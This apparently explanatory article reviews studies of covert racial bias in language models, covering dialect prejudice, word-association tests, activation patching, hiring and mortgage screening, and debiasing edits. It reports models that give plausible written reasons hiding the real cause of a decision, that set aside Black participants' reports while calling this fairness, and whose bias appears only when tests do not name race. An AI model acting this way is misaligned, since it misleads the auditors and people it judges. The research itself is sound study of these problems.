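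They used 2,019 tweets in African American English, each with a translation into Standard American English. One tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its translation begins "I am so happy". The researchers put each text into a prompt such as "a person who says ... tends to be" and recorded the probability of each possible next word:

*P*(*x* | *v*(*t*))

Here *t* is the tweet, *v* is the surrounding prompt and *x* is a word such as "lazy" or "intelligent". If "lazy" has a probability of 0.2% after the first version and 0.1% after the second, the model associates laziness more with the first dialect. The rest of the prompt is identical, so the difference must come from the dialect. The team used several prompts because small changes in wording can alter a model's predictions.

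They repeated the experiment with 2,000 tweets that were not translations of one another. This comparison is less controlled but more realistic, since people who write in different dialects often write about different subjects. Results from the two sets were consistent overall.

The study covered 12 models: four sizes of GPT-2, two of RoBERTa, four of T5, and one version each of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had been trained with human feedback.

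### Traits, jobs and verdicts

Hofmann and colleagues took their adjectives from the Princeton Trilogy, a series of studies that began in 1933. Participants in these studies chose from a list the five adjectives they thought best described an ethnic group. The team's preprint, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), reports the strongest associations.

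| Who or what was tested | Five strongest associations |
|---|---|
| Americans in 1933, about African Americans | Lazy, ignorant, musical, religious, stupid |
| Americans in 2012, about African Americans | Loud, loyal, musical, religious, aggressive |
| GPT-4, about African Americans | Passionate, intelligent, ambitious, artistic, brilliant |
| GPT-4, about writers of African American English | Suspicious, aggressive, loud, rude, ignorant |

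GPT-4's overt associations were all positive, but its covert ones were all negative. Averaged across the models, the covert associations were more negative than any recorded in the human studies. This comparison needs some caution because survey respondents may hide prejudices they think others will condemn.

When the models matched writers to jobs, they associated users of African American English less with jobs on average, across 84 occupations. The jobs they associated with the dialect tended to have lower prestige. Cook, soldier and guard were among the jobs most strongly associated with it, while psychologist, professor and economist were among the least. The strength of the association explained only about 19% of the variation in prestige.

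In a hypothetical trial, the only evidence was a tweet by the defendant that had nothing to do with the crime. The models convicted 68.7% of the time when the tweet was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in Standard American English. When told that the defendant had committed first-degree murder, they chose death over life imprisonment 27.7% of the time for African American English and 22.8% for Standard American English. These results show that dialect alone can change a model's verdict, but the rates don't predict what a model would do with a real case file, which should contain relevant evidence.

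The prejudice does not seem to be a general bias against unusual English. The team tested other dialects, including Appalachian English, and texts with random errors, and concluded that neither could adequately explain the results. All eight features of African American English that the team tested individually, including "finna" (about to) and "ain't", evoked the stereotypes. Texts with more of these features evoked them more strongly.

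### Before and after human feedback

Hofmann and colleagues studied the effect of human feedback by comparing GPT-3, which was trained without it, with its successor, GPT-3.5. They scored the five strongest adjectives for favourability, from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive). The figures below are from the preprint.

| Association | GPT-3, no human feedback | GPT-3.5, human feedback |
|---|---|---|
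| Overt: model asked about African Americans | −0.22 | 1.05 |
| Covert: model given African American English | −1.15 | −1.03 |

The overt list changed from "aggressive, loud, radical, musical, lazy" to "brilliant, passionate, musical, imaginative, artistic". The covert list changed from "dirty, ignorant, stupid, loud, lazy" to "lazy, aggressive, dirty, rude, suspicious". The small rise in covert favourability could easily be due to chance.

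Hofmann and colleagues go further in places, writing that models trained with human feedback show stronger covert prejudice. Their direct comparison doesn't establish this, because the increase in the strength of covert stereotypes (from 0.153 to 0.187) was not statistically significant. The gap between covert and overt bias widened because overt bias decreased. The comparison also covers only GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which may differ in ways unrelated to human feedback.

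Covert prejudice increased with model size, even though larger models were better at processing African American English and showed less overt prejudice. A developer who tested only for overt bias would have concluded that larger models were less prejudiced.

### Suppression or a narrow lesson

GPT-3.5 behaves as if it had a suppression fix triggered by mentions of race. According to Hofmann and colleagues, developers may remove overt racism because everyone knows about it, while few people notice dialect prejudice. They add that the commonly used sets of human ratings contain no examples that teach a model to treat speakers of the two dialects equally.

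The same results could also occur if training replaced what GPT-3.5 associates with the words "African Americans" but left a separate association with "finna" and "ain't" untouched. That would be a representational fix that was too narrow. Comparing overt and covert answers can't distinguish this from suppression.

Human feedback cannot be the only cause of the gap between overt and covert stereotypes. RoBERTa and T5 were not trained with it, ytheir overt stereotypes were also more positive than any recorded in people, and their covert ones more negative. Hofmann and colleagues point to the filtering of openly racist text from training data. T5, for example, was trained on C4, which was filtered with a blocklist.

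In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee and colleagues found that GPT-2 had learned to bypass its toxic weight vectors rather than remove them, which makes suppression more plausible. Racial stereotypes might survive in the same way, though the study covered only toxic language in one small model. *Silenced Biases* (Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues, 2025) examined bias more directly and found that a model's refusals can hide bias that remains inside it.

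Under either explanation, a company choosing a chatbot can learn little about how it will judge a message in dialect from a good score on questions that name race. For a developer, the right remedy depends on which explanation is correct. Training on dialect should help if the earlier training was too narrow, but if the model has learned only when to hide a stereotype, it may just learn to hide it when it sees dialect too.

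### Dialect tests on newer models

*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small GPT-4 model on the same 2,019 pairs of tweets. The models rated tweets from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, including intelligence, laziness and politeness. They still rated the African American English versions more negatively.

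The gap grew when a model was given both versions of a tweet side by side. Employers and moderators often ask models to rank people or posts, so testing one message at a time, as Hofmann and colleagues did, may underestimate the bias in such uses.

Telling the models which dialect each tweet was in increased the bias further. Kondapally and colleagues present this as contradicting Hofmann and colleagues, who found that overt stereotypes were more positive. But Hofmann and colleagues asked about African Americans, while Kondapally and colleagues named only the dialect and avoided linking it to a demographic group. Alignment training may have taught models to speak well of a race without teaching them to do the same for a dialect. If so, even an explicit dialect label can fail to trigger the behavior they learned.

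Another limitation is that Kondapally and colleagues asked the models to rate the content of each tweet, not the person who wrote it. A low score for "sophistication" could partly reflect an informal style, and marking down style is a less serious fault than calling the writer unintelligent. The scores for intelligence and laziness are harder to excuse this way, because both versions of a tweet expressed the same intent.

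The team then tried a representational fix aimed at dialect. They trained a model to give both versions of each tweet the score it had originally given the Standard American English version. When Llama-3.1-8B rated tweets separately, as in the training data, this reduced bias on some traits, including sophistication. The improvement did not hold consistently across traits when the model did the closely related task of comparing tweets side by side. Adding an instruction to the prompt reduced bias in most cases, but its effect varied from one run to the next.

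Alignment training may even work against dialect speakers. Developers often replace human raters with a *reward model*, a program trained to predict which answers people prefer. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites a study in which reward models were on average 4% less accurate on texts in African American English and tended to disfavour them. Training a chatbot with such a model does little to reward respect for the dialect. The toxicity filters that penalised harmless dialect had a similar fault.

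Kondapally and colleagues tested three models, none of them among the strongest of 2026, so their results may not apply to the newest chatbots.

### Pairing words

Psychologists use the Implicit Association Test (IAT) to look for prejudices that people don't report. Participants press keys to sort words and pictures into categories as fast as they can. Responding faster when "Black" shares a key with "unpleasant" than when it shares one with "pleasant" counts as a sign of bias. Psychologists disagree about whether the result reveals a hidden attitude or only reflects which ideas occur together in a person's surroundings, and about how well it predicts behaviour.

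A language model has no comparable reaction time, so Bai and colleagues measured its choices. They gave it a shuffled list of words and told it to write one of two group names after each. The bias score is

Bias = share of group A's words that fit its stereotype + share of group B's words that fit its stereotype − 1

In one test, GPT-4 assigned all eight pleasant words, such as "marvelous", to "white" and all eight unpleasant words, such as "agony", to "black". This gave it a score of 1, the highest possible. Assigning the words at random would give a score of about zero.

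Bai and colleagues tested eight models with alignment training, including versions of GPT, Claude and Llama. On average the models showed bias on 19 of 21 stereotypes, and the bias was strongest for race. Larger models tended to show more bias. The models never refused a word-association question, but they refused about 20% of a second set of questions about decisions, mostly those about guilt or weapons. Evidently the models didn't treat sorting words as a test of prejudice that called for caution.

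The second set of questions tested whether these associations affect choices about people. A typical prompt asked the model to invent a Black and a white preschooler in a drawing competition and decide which should draw "painful" and which "joyful". The models tended to make the stereotyped choice, though less consistently than in the word test. As in the dialect study, GPT-4 was less biased when it judged one person at a time.

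In GPT-4, a one-point rise in the word-association score multiplied the odds of a biased decision by about 2.7. This evidence is weaker than it seems because GPT-4 did both tasks in the same prompt. Its word pairings were already in the context when it made the decision, so it may have made the decision match them.

The measured racial bias also depended on the words used. It was strongest with the word "black", smaller with African and Arab names, and absent with Asian and Hispanic names. "Black" is also a colour, with unpleasant meanings in English that have no obvious connection to people. A model that pairs "black" with "tragic" might therefore reflect the colour's association with mourning clothes rather than an association with African Americans.

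### Race or colour?

Sun and colleagues studied this ambiguity in Llama 3 70B by changing the prompts to make one meaning clear. Alignment training had reduced the model's overt bias but raised its share of biased word pairings from 64.1% to 91.4%.

| Word-pairing prompt for the aligned 70B model | Share of biased pairings |
|---|---|
| "Black" and "white" alone | 91.4% |
| "Black" and "white", with colour stated | 93.6% |
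| Racially distinctive names, such as DeShawn and Jake | 38.5% |

The aligned model fell below 50% with names, leaning slightly against the stereotype. With the bare words, it behaved almost exactly as it did with prompts about colour.

To check this inside the model, the researchers used *activation patching*, which copies a model's internal activations from one prompt into another. They worked with the smaller Llama 3 8B. First they took the activations for "black" and "white" from a word-pairing prompt. They then inserted them into a question that asked whether a masked word referred to race or color, and measured how the probability of each answer changed:

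Race-blind score = change in *P*(color) − change in *P*(race)

A positive score means that the copied activations pushed the model towards "color", and a negative score means that they pushed it towards "race".

| Source of the activations | With alignment training | Without alignment training |
|---|---|---|
| "Black" and "white" alone | 0.188 | −0.022 |
| Colour stated | 0.189 | −0.022 |
| Racially distinctive names | −0.345 | −0.038 |

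The unaligned model's scores were all close to zero, meaning an almost even split between the two meanings. The aligned model's scores for the bare words and for stated colours were nearly identical, but it could still represent race when the input included names. A second method, which turns a model's activations into sentences, gave consistent results, producing 74.4% fewer race-related descriptions for the aligned model than for the unaligned one.

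Sun and colleagues blame the rise in biased pairings on this failure to represent race, but their figures are also consistent with a less troubling interpretation. Suppose the model makes a biased pairing 93.6% of the time when it reads the words as colours and 38.5% when it reads them as races. It would then reach 91.4% overall if it read them as colours 96% of the time. If the same two rates held for the unaligned model, it would reach its 64.1% by reading them as colours 46% of the time, close to the even split they found in the smaller model.

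On those assumptions, alignment training changed which meaning the model used, without necessarily strengthening any belief about Black people. The assumptions are rough because names and colour words are different prompts, and the unaligned model may have had different rates. But the calculation shows that colour symbolism could account for much of the rise from 64.1% to 91.4%.

The researchers anticipate part of this objection. They count a pairing as biased whenever someone could plausibly interpret it as racial, whatever the model internally represents. That standard is fair for text that people will read, because someone who sees "black" beside "guilty" has reason to be offended. But it is a poor way to predict how the model will treat a Black job applicant, whom a prompt is more likely to identify by name than by the word "black".

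Colour symbolism can't explain the dialect results, because the test uses tweets and doesn't depend on the word "black". Hofmann and colleagues' study is therefore stronger evidence of covert racism than the word-pairing tests, even though those tests show larger effects.

### Restoring the racial meaning

To restore the racial meaning, Sun and colleagues copied activations from the phrase "Race: black and white" into the 8B model's word-pairing prompts, which lowered the share of biased pairings from 97.3% to 71.2%.

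Pairings of "black" with weapons fell from 90% to 57.5%, with negative words from 100% to 75%, and with guilt from 100% to 82.5%. Edits to the model's early layers worked best, and those after layer 18 of 32 did little. This suggests that the early layers determine which meaning the model uses, and that later steps depend on the result.

Fine-tuning had a larger effect. The team trained the model on 431 examples in which an ambiguous question about "black" and "white" received an answer about race, and biased pairings fell to 42.4%. The rate was 42.3% when they trained only the first 20 layers and 58.7% when they trained only the last 12.

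This fix also reduced bias on overt questions, which it did not target. After training in the early layers, the model's overt bias fell from 61.1% to 11.5%, and its bias on a standard set of questions about race fell from 46.5% to 26.4%. Training all the layers reduced overt bias further, to 0.5%, but the model then failed to give a clear answer 16.8% of the time, compared with 3.7% after training only the early layers and 0.7% before any training. Some of the apparent gain from training all the layers may therefore have come from unclear answers.

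Two details complicate the explanation that representing race activates a safety rule. Before the fix, the 8B model agreed with racist associations 61.1% of the time, compared with 8.1% for the 70B model, so it had much less of a safety rule to activate. Also, one of the fine-tuning examples mentioned unequal enforcement and corporate bias, so the model may have learned about discrimination as well as that "black" can mean a race. The internal edit is a cleaner test because it copied only a representation, and it had a smaller effect.

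Sun and colleagues write that the fine-tuned model recognises and then suppresses the bias. To find out whether the underlying association survives, researchers would have to make the model represent race while disabling its safety training, then check whether the biased pairings returned.

### Time to reason

Many newer models produce intermediate steps before they answer, called *reasoning*, which may let them recognize a word-pairing task as a test of prejudice. In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Apsel and Jones (2026) repeated Bai and colleagues' test on models from 2024 and 2025, with and without reasoning. They ran it 50 times for each of 15 stereotypes, five of them about race. The scores below are averages over all 15, on the scale where zero means no bias and 1 is the maximum.

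| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (GPT-4.1 / o3) | 0.413 | 0.130 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.589 | 0.181 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.519 | 0.491 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.462 | 0.461 |

Reasoning cut the score by about 69% for the OpenAI and Claude models and made no significant difference for the other two. The Claude result is more reliable than the OpenAI one because it compares the same model with reasoning switched on and off. GPT-4.1 and o3 are different models, so something other than reasoning may have contributed to the drop. For Llama, which has no reasoning switch, Apsel and Jones told the model to think step by step.

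They had expected reasoning to weaken every kind of automatic association. To test this, they used words that are neutral in meaning but tend to appear near positive or negative ones. "Cause" often appears near words such as "damage", and "restore" near "peace". Reasoning did not reduce the models' bias about these words.

This suggests that reasoning helps when alignment training has given the model a rule to apply, such as not linking Black people with guilt, but does not remove associations in general. The results by topic support this interpretation. Reasoning helped most with race and guilt, a stereotype widely known to be offensive. It made almost no difference to skin tone, where the test uses words such as "dark" and "light" that have many other meanings and so are harder to recognize as a test of prejudice.

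Users encounter less bias when reasoning is on. But a company that turns reasoning off to save time or money could bring the bias back, just as removing a suppression fix does.

### Setting people's reports aside

Training a model to be careful about race can harm people even if the model never insults them. *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (Arnold, Calvo and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models disregard what a person reports when the prompt describes that person's race.

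The experiment used a guessing game with two urns, one holding mostly red chips and the other mostly blue. The model sees a chip from one of the urns and must estimate which urn it came from. Another participant then draws a chip from the same urn and reports its colour. The report is true 80% of the time, but the model isn't told this and must rate the participant's reliability. A rating of 0.5 means that the model treats the report as uninformative and ignores it.

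The cost of doing so follows from probability theory. If a share *p* of each urn's chips match its name and the participant has reliability *q*, a report of "red" should multiply the odds on the red urn by

((1 − *p*) + *q*(2*p* − 1)) ÷ (*p* − *q*(2*p* − 1))

For example, if *p* and *q* are both 0.8, the factor is 0.68 ÷ 0.32, or about 2.1. If the urns were equally likely before, the red one now has a 68% chance. If *q* is 0.5, the factor is 1, so the chance stays at 50% whatever the participant said.

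The researchers changed only the description of the participant, from "another participant" to phrases such as "a Black male professor". The table shows four of the ten model set-ups they tested, all with high reasoning effort.

| Model | Reports set aside: Black / white | Average reliability otherwise: Black / white |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 46% / 9% | 0.85 / 0.81 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30% / 33% | 1.00 / 1.00 |
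| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39% / 29% | 0.78 / 0.76 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% / 0% | 0.91 / 0.86 |

Luna set aside reports from Black participants five times as often as those from white participants, although it trusted Black participants slightly more when it did assess them. By contrast, Opus 5 never set a report aside, and Terra with low reasoning effort did so more often for white participants (47%) than for Black ones (35%). The difference for Sonnet 5 was not significant.

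An auditor who looked only at the reports that Luna assessed would conclude that it slightly favoured Black participants. To include the others, Arnold and colleagues calculate

Overall reliability = (1 − *π*) × *d* + *π* × 0.5

where *π* is the share of reports set aside and *d* is the average reliability given to the rest. For Luna this gives 0.69 for Black participants and 0.78 for white ones. Even this average can hide the difference. Luna set aside 27% of reports from a Black male professor and 10% of those from a white one, but the extra trust it gave the Black professor at other times brought both averages to 0.77.

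Luna's explanations described this as fairness. In one, it wrote that it would not adjust reliability for race, gender or profession, then chose 0.5, citing a lack of information about the participant's honesty. It more readily trusted white participants, though it had just as little information about them. Arnold and colleagues believe that alignment training taught the model to drop the whole assessment when it should have dropped only the racial description. They did not compare a model with and without that training, so this remains an inference.

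The models' explanations also depended on particular words. In English, Luna mentioned identity in 65% of the cases where it set aside a report from someone described as "Black". In Spanish, the explanations mentioned *afrodescendiente* in 70% of such cases but never *negro*, though both words can describe a Black person. This difference fits a rule triggered by particular words better than a rule about people, which should apply to both terms.

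More reasoning widened the racial gap in Luna. When the prompt described participants' race, gender and status, the gap between Black and white participants was 21 percentage points at low reasoning effort and 39 at high. Apsel and Jones found that more reasoning had the opposite effect on stereotyped word pairings. The results are compatible if reasoning makes a model more likely to apply what it learned about race, which helps when the correct response is to avoid a stereotype but hurts when the model needs to weigh what someone has said.

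Adding instructions didn't help either. When the prompt warned that reports were not always accurate, the share of reports that Luna at low effort set aside rose from 34% to 72% for Black participants and from 13% to 37% for white participants. When told to treat the description as irrelevant, it treated groups more equally, but mainly because it set aside most reports from every group (63% to 93%), including those from people the prompt did not describe.

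Feedback was the remedy that worked. Arnold and colleagues extended the game to 12 rounds, scored the model's estimates of reliability and told the model after each round whether the report had been true. By the last rounds, the gap between the model's trust in Black and white participants with identical records was below 0.02 in four of the five set-ups. Scoring the estimates without revealing whether the reports were true made most models worse, and Luna disregarded nearly every report.

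This method corrects a model against measured results, as Meta's system for housing ads does, but it is harder to use outside a game. When a chatbot helps sort complaints or emergency calls, people may never find out which ones were truthful, and they may not check those the chatbot ignores from the start.

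## Hiring by language model: instructions compared with internal edits

When Arnold and colleagues told GPT-5.6 Luna to treat a participant's description as irrelevant, it set aside most reports, no matter who made them. Instructions against bias had looked more promising in earlier tests, where a model decided whether someone should get a job or a loan. Researchers have also tried an internal edit for CV screening, using the same models and prompts as the tests of instructions, so the two kinds of fix can be compared directly.

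### Instructions in a simple test

In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023) tested Claude 2.0, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. They used a language model to help write 70 yes-or-no questions about decisions such as whether to make a job offer, approve a mortgage or grant parole. "Yes" was always the better outcome for the person. Each question described the person in about a paragraph, and the team varied only age, gender and race, which gave 9,450 versions.

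For a group whose chance of a "yes" is *p*, compared with a chance of *p*₀ for a 60-year-old white man, the discrimination score is roughly

Score = ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) − ln(*p*₀ ÷ (1 − *p*₀))

A score of zero means equal treatment. If the white man has a 50% chance, a score of 1 means the other person has a 73% chance.

Claude 2.0 favoured women, non-binary people and people who were not white, and disfavoured people over 60. The racial preference was much smaller when only a name suggested the person's race, and for Black people it was then too small to distinguish from chance.

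The team then added sentences to the prompt. One version told the model that discrimination was illegal. Another said the personal details were included because of a technical quirk and asked the model to decide as if it had never seen them. Each lowered the average score to about 0.15, a score that would raise a 50% chance to 54%. The new decisions correlated with the original ones at about 0.92, so the model had not started giving everyone the same answer.

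Tamkin and colleagues warned that the results might change if people gave the model longer documents, such as CVs.

### Adding an employer

Karvonen and Marks (2025) submitted more than 100 real CVs from IT workers to language models in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*. They put different names and pronouns on each CV, such as Tamika Williams (she/her) and Todd Baker (he/him), and compared how often a model recommended an interview.

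Every prompt contained one of four instructions against bias. The shortest was a reminder that discrimination is illegal. Another, taken from Tamkin and colleagues, also forbade favouring historically disadvantaged groups. A third told the model to check its hidden assumptions, and the longest explained the principles of equal opportunity.

When given only a CV and an instruction, all four open models showed racial gaps in interview rates of less than 2 percentage points. The researchers then added the company's name, the job's location and text about company culture from its careers page, as a real employer might. In some tests they also told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The gaps then reached 12 points when averaged across the four instructions, and 15 points with a single instruction.

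Closed models also became biased. With Meta's details in the prompt, the racial gap was 8.9 points for Claude 4 Sonnet, 8.4 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 6.6 for GPT-4o. Gemini's gap was 10.8 points under the instruction that forbade favouring disadvantaged groups.

Asking for a short written reason before the answer reduced the gaps. Karvonen and Marks describe the bias as eliminated in this setting, but their figures still show a gap of about 4 points for GPT-4o. When they added the top-10% limit, the gaps for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose above 7 points.

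Part of the change may come from how many candidates the models accepted. In the simple test, Mistral Small recommended 87% of candidates, which left little room to treat two versions of a CV differently. With Meta's details, it recommended only 40%. The simple test may therefore have hidden some bias. This probably isn't the whole explanation, because GPT-4o turned down a quarter of candidates in the simple test and still had a gap of only about 1 point.

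Instructions have also failed on CVs written in Japanese. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) tested five models, and all five favoured women even when the prompt told them to disregard names and gender.

### The favoured groups

Whenever Karvonen and Marks found a substantial bias, it favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. Human employers have tended to do the opposite. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) cites a field experiment in which large US companies' callback rate was 1.6 percentage points higher for applicants with white-sounding names.

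Gao and colleagues gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of short candidate profiles for real job adverts, with no instruction to avoid bias. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured white-sounding names by 2.12 points. Of the 13 newer models, nine favoured Black-sounding names, by up to 3.01 points, and four had no significant gap. One of those four was GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026. The apparent reversal since 2023 is based on a single older model. The newer models came from eight companies, so the preference is not limited to one developer.

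The direction of the bias can still change with the wording of a job advert. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) found that inclusive language led models to favour non-white candidates, while coded language about "cultural fit" disadvantaged them. But when Karvonen and Marks deleted every phrase about diversity from Meta's text, the preference for Black and female candidates remained about as strong, so inclusive language is not the only trigger.

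Tamkin and colleagues suggest two possible causes. The people who rated answers during alignment training may have had different preferences from the typical American voter, or the model may have overgeneralised from training examples meant to counter racism and sexism. The second would be goal misgeneralisation. A model can learn "don't treat people worse because they are Black" from examples of insults to Black people, but those examples fit "treat Black people more favourably" equally well. To test this, a developer would have to train the same model with and without those examples.

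Some people will object less to a bias that favours disadvantaged groups. Tamkin and colleagues do not try to settle that dispute, while Gao and colleagues argue that a screener which favours either group fails the basic requirement of equal treatment. Even a supporter of affirmative action has reason to worry about a preference that grows or shrinks with the text of a careers page, because the employer has not chosen it and may not know about it.

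These results do not show that hiring software is free of bias against Black applicants. Gao and colleagues report that in June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that the software company Workday must face claims that its screening algorithms discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers. The judge did not decide whether the claims are true.

### Written reasons that leave out race

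A recruiter may not be able to spot the bias by reading the reasons the model gives. In settings where the decisions were clearly biased, Karvonen and Marks searched those reasons for keywords and asked GPT-4o to review them, and found no mention of race or gender.

The researchers also examined 63 CVs on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the name and pronouns changed. The model never acknowledged this cause in its reasoning. In one case it accepted Tamika Williams, saying that her skills from government and military work would transfer to a technology company. It rejected Todd Baker, who had the same CV, partly citing the fact that his experience came from that work.

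Each explanation sounds sensible alone, so a recruiter would have to compare the two decisions to notice the problem. Models also justify contradictory answers on harmless subjects. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* reports that models asked separately whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X sometimes argued for "yes" both times. Written reasoning can still contain some evidence of bias. *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?* found a correlation between bias in five models' reasoning and bias in their answers, though it was below 0.6 in most cases.

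### How the internal edit works

Karvonen and Marks tried to remove the difference a name makes inside each model. They ran each model on the short, machine-written questions from Tamkin and colleagues and recorded its activations. At each layer, they averaged the activations for inputs with white-associated names, did the same for Black-associated names, and subtracted one average from the other.

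They divided each coordinate of this difference by its usual spread to keep highly variable coordinates from dominating, then scaled the result to length 1 to get a direction *u* that tracks race. They found a direction for gender in the same way.

The next step was to find the neutral point on the race direction, halfway between the two group averages *r*₁ and *r*₂:

*b* = ½(*r*₁ · *u* + *r*₂ · *u*)

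While the model reads a CV, the edit replaces each activation *v* with

*v*′ = *v* − (*v* · *u* − *b*)*u*

The product *v* · *u* is the activation's position along the race direction. The edit changes that position to *b* and leaves everything at right angles to *u* unchanged. Karvonen and Marks applied the edit for race and gender together, in every layer and at every word or word fragment.

Suppose a model has only two dimensions, with equal spread in both. The average activation is (8, 9) for white-associated names and (2, 1) for Black-associated names. The difference is (6, 8), which has length 10, so *u* is (0.6, 0.8). The two averages lie at 12 and 2 along this direction, so *b* is 7.

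| Version of the CV | Activation before | Position along *u* | Activation after |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-associated name | (9, 7) | 11 | (6.6, 3.8) |
| Black-associated name | (3, −1) | 1 | (6.6, 3.8) |

The later layers now receive the same numbers for both versions, so they produce the same output for both. A real model has thousands of dimensions, and two names differ in more ways than race, so the edited activations end up similar rather than identical.

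A simpler edit would set the position to zero instead of 7. Both versions would then end up at (2.4, −1.8), which is beyond the Black-associated average rather than between the two group averages. When Karvonen and Marks tried zeroing, it damaged the Gemma-3 models so badly that they stopped giving valid answers.

### What the edit achieved and what it cost

The table gives the interview rate for Black candidates minus the rate for white candidates, in percentage points, averaged over the four instructions. The last column gives the change in the model's score after the edit on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

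| Model | Simple test | Meta's details | Meta's details with the edit | Change in MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 1.9 | 11.6 | −0.6 | −0.10 |
| Gemma-3 12B | −0.7 | 10.3 | 0.2 | −3.71 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 0.5 | 3.8 | 0.5 | −1.11 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.5 | 2.1 | −0.5 | −0.48 |

Karvonen and Marks report that the remaining bias, averaged over the four instructions, was typically under 1% and always below 2.5% in their tests. But with a single instruction, the edited Gemma-3 12B favoured women by 5.4 points in one test and white candidates by 4.5 points in another.

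The edit generalised well from the invented one-paragraph cases that supplied its directions to real CVs surrounded by company text. It also worked when the CVs contained no names. For that test, the researchers added membership of an alumni network from either a historically Black institution (Howard or Morehouse) or a mainly white one (Georgetown or Emory). The models favoured graduates of the historically Black institutions by up to 7.6 points, and the edit reduced the average gaps to about 2 points or less.

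An employer who only deleted names would have missed this proxy. The colleges differ in more than race, but an edit built from names would probably not remove a gap caused by another difference, such as prestige. Karvonen and Marks cite an earlier edit of this general kind that cut bias by about half but transferred poorly to new prompt wordings.

The edit also changed the share of candidates the models recommended for interview. With Meta's details, Gemma-3 12B had recommended 48% of white candidates and 59% of Black candidates. After the edit it recommended 67% of both. Removing a preference does not explain why both rates rose above 59%, though Karvonen and Marks say such shifts mainly reflect correcting bias. Mistral Small instead recommended about 33% of each group after the edit, close to its earlier rate for white candidates. An employer would need to check the edited model's overall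 recommendation rate as well as the gap between groups.

The edit acts while the model runs and leaves its weights unchanged, so the bias should return if someone switches the edit off. In that respect, the edit resembles a suppression fix. But it does not depend on a list of names or phrases, which probably explains why it still worked with college affiliations. Karvonen and Marks tested the edit with the instructions still in the prompt and did not compare it with retraining.

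### Equal decisions with different internals

Even when an instruction works, the model may still represent the concept it is supposed to ignore. In *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) told small open models not to mention a concept. Even when the models obeyed, the concept was easier to detect in their activations than when the prompt had never raised it. The study did not examine race, but an instruction to disregard race also has to mention it.

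In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, a preliminary draft, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) looked for hidden racial information behind fair mortgage decisions. Both work at the Bank of England but wrote in a personal capacity. They created 1,500 pairs of applications that matched in credit score, income, loan and location, and differed only in a racially associated name.

Gemma-3 12B would have passed an ordinary audit. It approved 27.27% of the applications with white-associated names and 27.13% of those with Black-associated names. It made different decisions on the two applications in only 22 pairs, favouring the white-associated name in 12 of them.

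The average difference between the two versions' activations in Gemma-3 grew from almost nothing in the first layer to about 1,200 in the second-to-last, then fell to about 8 in the last. These figures exaggerate the growth because Gemma-3's activations are unusually large. The difference was only about 1% of the activations' size both midway through the network and near the end.

To test whether this difference could affect decisions, Tripathy and Buckmann added multiples of it to the activations:

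*h*′ = *h* + *α*μ

Here *h* is the original activation, μ is the average Black-minus-white difference at that layer, and *α* is the strength of the push. Among 32 approved applications with white-associated names, a push of strength 40 in layers 18 to 24 turned almost every approval into a denial. Pushing rejected applications in either racial direction rarely produced an approval.

Tripathy and Buckmann conclude that the model contains a suppressed bias with a particular direction. Their experiment shows that this information can change a decision, but a push of 40 is 40 times the average difference that changing the name makes. The contrast between approvals and denials may only mean that approvals are easier to overturn.

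A control test gives some support to the racial explanation. Differences between names associated with the same race were much less effective at overturning approvals. But those differences were also smaller, so multiplying them by the same number produced a weaker edit.

The results only partly carried over to other models. Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-8B also made equal decisions while the internal difference grew. In Qwen, however, the push had the most effect on applications with Black-associated names, and in Llama it made the answers incoherent.

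Gemma-3 12B is also one of the models that Karvonen and Marks edited. It treated mortgage applicants equally but favoured Black job candidates by 10 points when the prompt included details about Meta. In the mortgage task, amplifying the racial difference led to denials instead. A hidden representation of race therefore does not necessarily push every decision in the same direction, and equal treatment on one prompt is weak evidence of equal treatment on another.

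### Erasing race or recognising it

Sun and colleagues reduced bias by making a language model represent race, while Karvonen and Marks reduced it by removing racial information. Both results can hold because the tasks give the models different information. In the word-pairing task, the model read "black" as a colour, so it did not apply its trained caution about race. In CV screening, the names already signalled race, and the model responded by favouring Black candidates.

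On this explanation, alignment training taught models to be careful with Black people's interests whenever they recognise race. This care is useful when it stops a model from linking "black" with "guilty", but it causes unequal treatment when two candidates have the same qualifications. It would help to make the model recognise race in the first case and to remove race in the second.

The explanation predicts that applying the hiring edit, which removes race, to the word-pairing task would leave the bias unchanged or increase it, because the edit would remove the cue for caution but not the colour's unpleasant associations. The edit might also leave prejudice against African American English in place if that prejudice does not depend on the direction found from names. Neither team tested these predictions.

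A model can judge a programmer's CV without information about race, but it needs that information to assess a complaint of racial discrimination. A company could switch the edit on for CVs and off for complaints, which would be harder if it had retrained the model to remove all information about race.

### Using the edit outside the laboratory

Karvonen and Marks could not edit GPT-4o, Claude or Gemini, because these models are closed and outsiders cannot access their activations. Their evidence for the edit comes only from four open models with 12 to 27 billion parameters. An employer who uses a closed model can change the prompt or remove details from the CV, but only the company that runs the model could apply the edit.

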